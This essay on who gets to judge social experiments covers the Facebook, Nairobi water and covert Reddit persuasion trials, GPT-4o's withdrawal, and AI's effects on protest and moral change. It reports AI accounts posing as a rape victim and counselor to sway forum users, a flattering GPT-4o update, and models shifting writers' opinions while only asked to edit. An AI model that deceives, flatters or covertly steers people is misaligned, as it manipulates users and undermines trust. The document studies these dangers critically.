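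The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Cornell University, where two of the three worked, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Academics, lawyers and politicians objected after the paper came out. The journal's editor, Verma, then wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out, though as a private company it had no obligation to do so. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way and set up an internal panel to review sensitive research. It continued to test changes to the News Feed on its users.

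Facebook's word counts could detect a change of one word in a thousand, much as a pressure gauge might let a shoemaker find where a shoe pinches without asking the wearer. But the counts could not show whether people minded having their feeds altered. The company learned that only after people read about the experiment two years later.

### Cutting off water in Nairobi

Nairobi's water company brought piped water to several of the city's poorest settlements after 2014 and lent landlords part of the cost of connection. Many never paid. The company asked a team of economists for help, and *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements* (Coville, Galiani and colleagues, 2020) describes the two remedies they tested in 2018. In one, staff visited tenants, explained the bill and encouraged them to press their landlord to pay. In the other, the company threatened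 to cut off the water, and did so if nobody paid or agreed on a plan.

The visits had no effect. To test the threats, the researchers took housing compounds that were far behind on their bills, randomly chose 327 to receive a notice, and compared them with 674 on other streets. Within a month, about 41% of the landlords in the first group had paid something, compared with 11% in the second. The company cut off 96 compounds. Nine months later, the researchers found no difference between the groups in access to water, tenants' mental well-being or opinions of the company.

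When the paper appeared in 2020, social scientists and water specialists were appalled that poor people might have lost their water for research. Some compounds went without water for up to nine months, according to Devex's *A new research experiment in Kenya raises questions about ethics*. The researchers treated the landlords' contracts, which allowed disconnection, as consent. Tenants had signed nothing, although nearly all paid for water as part of their rent. In Africa Is Country's *When economists shut off your water* (2023), a landlord named Matthew said that his 95-year-old grandmother and a disabled tenant at his property had to relieve themselves in basins, which his wife emptied into a river.

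Residents also disputed the diagnosis, saying that people had stopped paying because water came for a few hours a week, if at all, and that they would gladly pay for a service that worked. The researchers' surveys partly support them. In one settlement, the share of compounds that had received water in the past week fell from 95% in 2014 to 40% in 2018, and about half of the landlords who were not paying blamed poor service. But Coville and colleagues found that service quality explained less of the nonpayment than landlords claimed, and thought that nonpayment was making the service worse.

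The researchers' main defense was that the company already planned to disconnect people who did not pay, so the trial only affected who received the notices. In two settlements outside the study, 8% of compounds had no service because of disconnection, compared with 2.9% in the study. An ethics board at Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organization, had asked about this beforehand. IPA (2020) explained that the board approved the trial after the researchers answered that it would not make anyone more likely to lose water. But the researchers noted in the first version of their paper that the company had rarely enforced its policy in poor areas, and New Frame, a South African news site, thought it unclear whether the company would have disconnected people without the study.

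The ethicist Douglas MacKay thinks the defense sets too low a standard. His *Enforcing Payment for Water Services* distinguishes the policy people get from the one their government owes them. In an unjust society, a researcher can leave people no worse off than before and still treat them unjustly. But MacKay does not conclude that the trial was wrong. If the company cannot keep supplying water without collecting its bills, it may have no duty to supply people who do not pay.

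The objections changed the paper more than they changed the policy. The first draft, *Enforcing Payment for Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Slums*, examined whether water companies were right to fear political trouble if they cut people off. The authors temporarily withdrew it, then changed the title, reduced the material on politics and added a long discussion of ethics. A leading economics journal published it in 2025.

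### Covert AI on a Reddit forum

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments there from accounts that seemed to belong to people. Some of the AI systems received only the post they were answering. Others also received a profile of the post's author, including age, ethnicity and politics, which another AI had guessed from the author's earlier comments. A third group imitated replies that had won deltas in the past.

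The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the personalized replies won deltas 18% of the time, the replies based only on the post 17%, and the imitations 9%. Human replies won them about 3% of the time. These figures come from 478 posts, because the researchers excluded more than half of their sample when those posts had been deleted.

The forum banned AI comments, and the researchers did not ask for an exception. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers*. The researchers falsely told the profiling AI that the users had given informed consent.

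In April 2025, the moderators told the Reddit forum's members about the experiment with AI-generated posts. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed 1,532 of the AI accounts' comments in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) and found that 42.9% included a claim to some identity or personal experience.

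For a pragmatist, these false identities are the worst part of the experiment. Dewey and Anderson rely on testimony like that of rape survivors, and an invented survivor supplies a false version of it and gives readers a reason to doubt real survivors. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether the forum could serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

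Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish. The university had formally warned the lead researcher, but it later told Swissinfo that this person had left before the study began and that the researchers were responsible (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). It promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

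The researchers had argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a comparison of AI with canvassers and champion debaters in which all participants gave informed consent without being told whether their partner was a person. The moderators of ChangeMyView also say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first.

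### Releasing and withdrawing AI models

AI companies change their products while hundreds of millions of people are using them, and learn from what those people do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after users complained. It later said that the update had done well in a trial with a small number of users, although some of its testers had felt that something was slightly off.

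In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the old model, and paying customers protested so strongly that the company restored it for them within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that this figure was low partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers.

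Users planned demonstrations outside OpenAI's headquarters. The #keep4o movement (2026) demanded that OpenAI restore access to GPT-4o, apologize, and release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others could run it. OpenAI retired the model on schedule. According to ITPro, the company said that the earlier feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT four weeks after GPT-4o.

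OpenAI's managers had apparently not expected that a version they considered better could feel like a loss to users, and they learned this from the protest. It is harder to say whether the users were right. People may become attached to a model because it flatters them, and families of some users who killed themselves have sued OpenAI over conversations with GPT-4o. Those families are affected parties too, and few of them would have wanted OpenAI to keep the model available.

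### Who decided, and what objections changed

| Experiment | Who chose the question | Who consented | Who judged the result | Who could stop it | What objections changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago councils and police meetings | State and city set goals; residents chose local problems | Voters, through elections | Officials and residents | Residents could change local plans; the state could end the program | Local aims and methods |
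| Facebook, 2012 | Facebook and the researchers | Users, only by accepting general terms | The researchers | Facebook | Method: internal review |
| Nairobi, 2018 | The water company and the researchers | Landlords, by contract; tenants signed nothing | The researchers, partly from residents' answers | The company; ethics boards could withhold approval | The paper's framing and its account of ethics |
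| Reddit, 2024–25 | The researchers | Nobody on the forum | The researchers, by counting deltas | The researchers; moderators and Reddit, once they knew | Method: stricter review; no publication |
| GPT-4o, 2025–26 | OpenAI | Users, only by accepting general terms | OpenAI, from usage and feedback | OpenAI | Timing, and the style of later models |

Chicago was the only case in which the people affected could regularly change the purpose of a trial. Facebook's users, Nairobi's tenants and Reddit's members learned that they had been in an experiment after it was over, when their objections could affect only the next one. GPT-4o's users noticed the change immediately, so they could object in time, and subscribers could also cancel. They won a delay but no say in the next decision.

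### Untested policy is also an experiment

Defenders of expert trials reply that governments and companies experiment on people all the time and usually learn nothing from it. A water company that cut off a whole district on a manager's hunch might harm more people than the Nairobi trial did, and nobody would find out whether the cutoff had helped. Facebook's software leaves posts out of the News Feed every day, whether or not anyone is studying the effects. If officials do not know which of two policies is better, assigning people to them by lottery is at least as fair as letting a manager decide, and the results may give officials a reason to drop the worse policy.

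The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and her colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a trial comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. The blogger at Thing of Things defends trials against an article in *The Economist* about Nairobi and calls the way people think about experiments "profoundly weird".

This argument is strongest when the policy would go ahead anyway. It is weaker if a trial leads officials to adopt or enforce a harsh policy they had mostly left unused, as critics suspected in Nairobi. It hardly applies to the Reddit study, since nobody was proposing a policy of letting AI pose as trauma victims. Propagandists may do so anyway, as the Zurich researchers could point out, and that is a reason to study the danger, but others have studied it with consent.

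*Involuntary experiments* (2019) goes much further than the critics of any one study by calling for a moratorium on social experiments in former colonies. It argues that involuntary trials on vulnerable people violate their personhood and continue a colonial practice. A moratorium would protect people from researchers' experiments, but the water company could still have cut off their water without studying the effects.

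Kitcher's condition of informed consent suits trials that people can decline, such as a conversation with a chatbot. It is hard to apply to a norm or a shared service, because tenants who share one tap cannot each choose whether to be in the trial. The condition would also give a veto to people who profit from a bad norm, such as Jamaica's planters, who would never have consented to the experiment of emancipation. Kitcher could say that his condition limits what researchers may do, not how a society ends an injustice, but in Nairobi the researchers were testing a public utility's policy.

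Groups can sometimes consent where individuals cannot. Jaidka and Ahmed think community consent matters in a case like Reddit's, where the moderators could have given or refused it. But it is difficult to find someone entitled to speak for the group. In Nairobi, for example, landlords signed on behalf of their compounds, and their tenants went without water.

### What a pragmatist can object to

Pragmatists can't object to trials as such, since they want societies to try things out. Disliking how researchers got a result also gives them no reason to reject it. The Nairobi trial is good evidence that threats make landlords pay, and nobody would have known the size of the effect without a comparison group.

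They can object that the trial addressed the company's question but not the residents'. In the follow-up survey, only 32% of landlords and 39% of tenants in the comparison group said they were satisfied with the company's services. Satisfaction was about the same among those who had received threats, so the researchers reported that the threats had not measurably harmed opinions of the company. But a trial that only compares two groups cannot detect a complaint that both share. If residents had helped design the trial, they might have asked the company to test a reliable supply against threats. The economists would still have had their comparison group and would have learned whether better service persuades people to pay.

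Pragmatists can also object when researchers read too much into silence. The first Nairobi draft took the lack of protest as a sign that cutting people off did no political damage. The political scientist Raul Pacheco-Vega told Devex that people may have stayed quiet because they lacked the political capital to feel safe protesting. The Zurich researchers reported that nobody on the forum had suspected AI. That showed how well the accounts passed for human, but it did not show that people accepted the experiment, since they had not noticed it.

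The Facebook study is harder for a pragmatist to condemn. It probably harmed very few people, and users could not have interpreted the word counts any better than the researchers did. Most people who object to it think Facebook had no right to use people without asking them. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed for Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), holds that people who take part in research are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks. Her claim is about what researchers owe people, and it would hold even if asking them taught the researchers nothing. Dewey's theory allows such claims but does not let them automatically outrank other moral evidence. A pragmatist who follows him can condemn the Facebook study, but can't promise to condemn every useful and nearly harmless experiment run without consent.

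## If institutions no longer depend on the people who object

OpenAI restored GPT-4o when paying customers protested in 2025. It didn't restore the model after protests in 2026, when few people still used it and the protesters had much less bargaining power.

AI could put many other people in their position. Taken together, the theories of Dewey, Misak, Anderson and Kitcher imply that a society learns from its moral mistakes under five conditions:

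1. People whom a norm harms can complain about it.
2. People with power over the norm have a reason to listen.
3. The society can try alternatives.
4. Norms stay open to revision after people have settled on them.
5. People who live with the results help judge them.

Few societies have met all five conditions. In the 1820s, for example, slaves in some British colonies could complain to magistrates, but their masters had little reason to listen. AI could affect each of them, because companies and governments can use it to do the work, advise the people in charge and write the rules. Suppose the nursing home's managers buy machines that lift and wash residents, a chatbot that takes complaints from staff, and software that drafts the shift rules.

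### Complaints that pass through AI

AI can make it easier to complain. A care assistant who writes poor English can use it to help her write a clear letter in seconds, and can ask it about sick leave law before she sends the letter.

Early experiments with AI as a mediator in group discussions were encouraging. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported on the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator that Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, the participants criticized it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. The revised statements also took account of the minority's criticism.

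The women in India's forest groups, who by custom were not supposed to contradict senior men, might have done better with such a mediator than at a meeting. But a mediator that looks for agreement may drop the most important demand. A mediator working with Wayland and Fuller, the two ministers who debated slavery in the 1840s, might have produced a statement that condemned cruel masters but not slavery itself.

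More recent work shows that AI can change the opinions expressed in people's writing even when its only task is to improve that writing. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models texts that people had written on contested topics and told the models to preserve the meaning. Models from all five families shifted the opinions in a consistent direction on most topics, for example toward gun control and against atheism. Most of the analysis covered rewrites that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, so a writer could easily have accepted them without noticing the change.

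Small shifts can grow as people respond to one another. Suppose everyone in a network starts at 50 on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favor). They give one-fifth of the weight to their original opinion and the rest to what their neighbors seem to think, while an AI, without their seeing it, moves every post a tenth of the way toward 100. The first edit adds only 5 points to a post, but in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, opinions eventually settle at about 64.

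The researchers also studied a feature of the social network X in which the chatbot Grok explains posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations were more often supportive when the post was pro-life, and the researchers traced this to one instruction from X. A company can therefore correct such a bias, or introduce one. The danger at the nursing home is similar, although nobody in this study was complaining to an employer. If the chatbot made each complaint slightly milder before the managers read it, the sick-leave rule would look more tolerable than it is.

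### What happens to a strike when machines do the work

Even a perfectly accurate complaint has no effect if the managers can safely ignore it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they cannot run without them. The argument has four steps:

1. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also influence them simply by being needed as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
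2. AI may come to do most of this work better or more cheaply, and competition will push companies and states to use it.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and strikes and boycotts lose their force too.
4. Lost influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence elsewhere. Companies that grow rich from AI, for example, can lobby governments and shape public opinion.

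Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence permanently in this way, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Strikes are the clearest case, because if machines did the care assistants' work, the nursing home's managers could wait out a strike. Boycotts would weaken too. Southern stores gave in to the 1960 sit-ins because they were losing business, but people who have lost their wages have less spending to withhold.

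Taxes give governments a reason to care whether their citizens are educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. These states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics.

Armies have a similar effect. A government that needs soldiers has reason to grant them rights, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Fighting also gave Black soldiers a way to refute the claim that they were unfit for freedom. A state that fought with machines would have less reason to grant rights in return for service, and fewer people would have the chance to refute such claims by fighting.

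AI surveillance may also let a government predict unrest and stop it early. For Anderson, this would take away evidence as well as the protesters' leverage, because the government would never find out how many people were willing to take risks to change a norm.

Slavery complicates the argument. Planters depended on their slaves for nearly everything but could force them to work, so they ignored the slaves' wishes for centuries. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to work, as Jamaica's freed people could when they moved inland. Being needed isn't strictly necessary either, since laws protect small children and animals. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present institutions give people some of what they want, not that those institutions are just.

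AI could still make things worse for people who can now refuse to cooperate. Buchanan asked how Kitcher's theory protects people who can neither help nor threaten anyone. In most societies such people have been a minority, and others with some power could speak for them. If AI did nearly all the work, most people might be in that position.

### Votes, laws and data centers

One reply is that people will still have votes and legal rights. Pensioners can't strike, but politicians listen to them because they vote. Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' money. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs their work, so it is only a partial test.

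AI also gives people new things to refuse. Data centers, for example, need land, water and electricity, and the people who live nearby can object. Data centers and jobs were issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians may rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. If AI writes laws too complicated for anyone to follow unaided, citizens will need AI to understand the laws they object to. A government could replace lost wages with payments to everyone, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

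Current elections can't refute this, because most voters still have economic power. But the attention to jobs and data centers suggests that people can notice the change while they still have the means to resist it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption would fail if voters used their remaining power to slow the technology or strengthen their legal rights. Both sides have reason to think timing matters, since a right is easier to win from a government that still needs something from its citizens.

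### Forty homes with the same adviser

AI should make it easier to try alternatives. The nursing home's software could draft ten sick-leave rules, estimate what each would cost and track how they worked. Managers could also simulate a rule before using it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) recommend simple mathematical models as a quick way to explore how AI might affect a society's norms, but add that simulations can't replace studies of real people. A simulation might predict uncovered shifts quite well and still leave out something the assistants would have mentioned on the first day.

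Variety is harder to preserve. If a company's forty homes all ask the same AI for a sick-leave rule, they may test one rule forty times. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate a related danger with two groups whose circumstances call for opposite values, represented as +1 and −1. If the groups don't influence each other, each reaches the values that suit it. If they influence each other as strongly as their circumstances influence them, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. Under still stronger influence, both approach zero, which suits neither. Developers who give every assistant the same values similarly draw groups' values together, even when the groups never talk to each other.

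Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, want developers to plan for such differences. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own name. Their title comes from Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt. They reject the idea that people would all agree if they had enough time and information, and they ask how people who keep disagreeing can live together. They make four proposals:

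- AI systems should know the setting they are working in, including local customs and people's roles.
- Communities should be able to adjust the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over how systems behave.

These proposals would preserve some of the variety that experiments in living need. Pragmatists also disagree about them, since Peirce and Misak tie truth to the beliefs that would survive all further inquiry, while Kitcher defines progress by the changes people would keep however long they discussed them.

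A more practical difficulty is that a community's most powerful members often set its norms. In the village where certain families could not own land or speak at meetings, the landowners would adjust the AI. A system that learned from approval and disapproval would learn mostly from people who felt free to express them. Leibo and colleagues could answer that outside authorities would set limits and give the landless someone else to appeal to. But the main aim of their proposal is to keep conflict under control, and the students at the lunch counters had to start a conflict before anyone would negotiate.

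The same problem arises over who counts as an affected party. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers and can divide up as needed. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. A state could likewise make an AI system answerable in court after its owner had died. This view is useful for thinking about legal responsibility, but if recognition is only a community's decision, it is hard to say what slave societies got wrong when they denied it to the people they enslaved. Anderson could say that they decided without listening to those people.

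### Whether AI freezes present opinion

Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgments about which answers are better. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a record of preferences contains no reasons. The record could show that people once accepted slavery and later rejected it, but this would look the same as a change in taste.

People's moral judgments also vary for no good reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over several sessions within about two weeks. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, more often for harder choices. Some seemed to have moved to a simpler way of deciding, while others were inconsistent.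 Developers can't tell from the choices alone why an answer changed. If they train on the first answers, they may preserve a view that someone has outgrown, but if they train on the last, they may copy the effects of boredom.

A larger risk comes from AI that learns from people who have already learned from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of people who each make their own observations and also consult one AI. The AI forms its view from theirs, but they treat its answer as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their updated opinions, and the cycle repeats. If the number of users, multiplied by the weight the AI gives each user and the weight each user gives the AI, exceeds 1, the repeated opinions outweigh any new evidence and the group becomes confident of something false. With 100 users, weights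 slightly above 0.1 are enough. However, people may give less weight to an opinion drawn from a large crowd, which would make the condition harder to meet.

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a language model and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarized their own views. On all four topics tested, the group ended up near one extreme. The evidence from real users is weaker. Over a year of ChatGPT conversations, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages shrank for GPT-4 but grew for GPT-3.5. Diversity tended to turn downward when OpenAI changed its models, but the researchers could not rule out other causes and called their evidence preliminary.

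Tomašev and colleagues study a slower kind of freezing. In their model, each user has a personal assistant that builds a picture of the user's values and pulls the user toward it. That picture is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant holds the user back when circumstances change. The table uses their formulas and usual settings. At each step, users move 5% of the way toward the values that fit their circumstances, and the assistant updates its picture by 10%. The last column assumes that institutions also move 5% of the way toward users' values at each step.

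| Strength of the assistant's pull | How far users lag behind | Pace of change when institutions follow users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 steps | 1/2 of the pace circumstances would set alone |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 1/7 |

Tomašev and colleagues call the combined slowdown of people and institutions "double stagnation". Users may not notice it, because an assistant that is out of date in the same way they are still seems to understand them. Flattery makes it harder to notice. Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that updates faster and influences its user less while the user is adjusting to new circumstances.

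The model assumes, however, that some set of values fits each situation best and that change moves toward it. The purpose of moral inquiry is to find those values, so an assistant can't use them to decide when to give up old ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not distinguish good changes from harmful ones, and that holding on to old values might protect people from losing their rights. An assistant that held on to what Germans valued in 1928 might have slowed their acceptance of Nazi norms after 1933. Pragmatists want norms to stay open to revision in response to evidence, and changing norms faster does not by itself achieve that.

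### Letting the public write the rules

AI companies also write rules for how their models should behave, and some have asked the public for help. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias. Anthropic later gave its main models a rule from this exercise about being accessible to people with disabilities. But its own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

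In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries, compared their views with its own rules, and changed some of the rules where the two differed. The company decided which suggestions to adopt.

Edelman and colleagues criticize the rules such exercises produce. One rule from Anthropic's exercise, "The AI should be fun", tells a model very little about what to do. They also worry that people will contribute political slogans. They prefer Moral Graph Elicitation, a method in which an AI interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The AI asks what they would pay attention to in deciding, so someone who might otherwise write "pro-life" or "pro-choice" may talk about kindness or support. Other participants then judge whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser.

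In a trial with 500 Americans, about 89% felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the result was fair. Like Kitcher's method, this one measures progress by whether people endorse the move from one position to the next. But the participants judged the values in conversation and did not live under them. A sample of the general public may also include few of the people a rule affects most. If a government uses AI to assess disability claims, 1,000 randomly chosen citizens will include few who have filed one. Claimants need a way to object after the system has started deciding their claims, and a survey held beforehand cannot provide that.

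### Could AI conduct moral inquiry for us?

If AI can interview people, summarize their views and draft rules, it might also work out which norms people should live by. Kitcher's standard seems to leave room for this, because his ideal conversation requires only that someone represent each affected party's perspective. An AI could simulate such a conversation overnight, with one participant speaking for the assistants, another for the managers and a third for the residents.

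There is a good case that such an inquiry would be less biased than ours. The planters misread the Golden Rule because they were living off their slaves, and an AI would not have that financial interest. It could consider millions of complaints, while a committee might hear from a few dozen people. Researchers could also swap the parties in a dispute and check whether the AI's verdict changed, a test nobody could run on a planter. And the AI could represent animals, small children and people not yet born, who can't organize a protest.

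*Bounded Morality* (2026) adds another reason not to make AI simply copy human moral judgment. People make moral judgments with limited time, memory and attention, so a system that imitates them may inherit those limits. A system with greater resources could consider more people and more consequences, which supports giving AI a large part in the reasoning. But the paper measures improvement against a given moral objective, and people often disagree about what the objective should be.

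Dewey and Anderson would ask where the AI gets its evidence, since they test a norm by the experience of the people living under it. If an AI had been trained in 1780 on everything then in print, its training data would have included a great deal by planters and merchants and very little by slaves. It might have found inconsistencies in the planters' arguments, and it might well have condemned slavery. But if asked what slaves would do with their freedom, it would probably have repeated the mistake of Condorcet, who also reasoned carefully about people he had never consulted.

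AI today has far better evidence and can ask people directly. Suppose it learned to predict the care assistants' opinions of any new shift rule with 95% accuracy. The managers would then learn little by asking the assistants about small changes to a familiar rule. But the AI's predictions would be harder to trust for a way of living that nobody had tried. People often find out what they want only by acting, as Dewey's walker did at the ditch. American abolitionists revised their measure of success only after they saw what Jamaica's freed people did.

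Anderson's contractualism raises a further objection. If a right norm is one that everyone could agree to live by, agreement is partly a decision, and predicting that people would agree can't replace it. Someone who correctly predicts that a friend would sell her house still can't sign the contract for her. Kitcher could accept this, because he wants real groups of citizens to meet and regards an imagined conversation as a substitute for when they can't. He also requires participants to use the best available information, which would normally include what the affected parties say. So he and Anderson differ mainly about what people may conclude when they can't ask those affected.

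The case for an unbiased AI also depends on nobody with a stake in the answer controlling it. X used one instruction to change how Grok explained posts about abortion. If the nursing home's managers chose the software, wrote its instructions and decided when to run it, those choices could reintroduce their power bias. Planters ignored abolitionists' sound arguments for decades, and the managers would likewise still need a reason to comply if the AI found against them.

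AI can still do much of the inquiry without making the final decision. It could suggest rules that nobody at the home had thought of and predict how each group would experience them. After three months, someone independent of the managers could compare those predictions with what people reported. The home's assistants would have to be free to answer without fear for their jobs, and to reopen the question if the rule worked badly.

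This is more difficult for residents with dementia, who may not be able to say what they think of a rule. An AI that watched for signs of distress might represent them better than managers who rarely visit the ward. Care assistants often do this now, because they notice when a resident is frightened or in pain and can complain on that person's behalf. If machines replace the assistants, the home loses those witnesses, and residents will need someone outside the home who receives the AI's reports and has the power to act on them.
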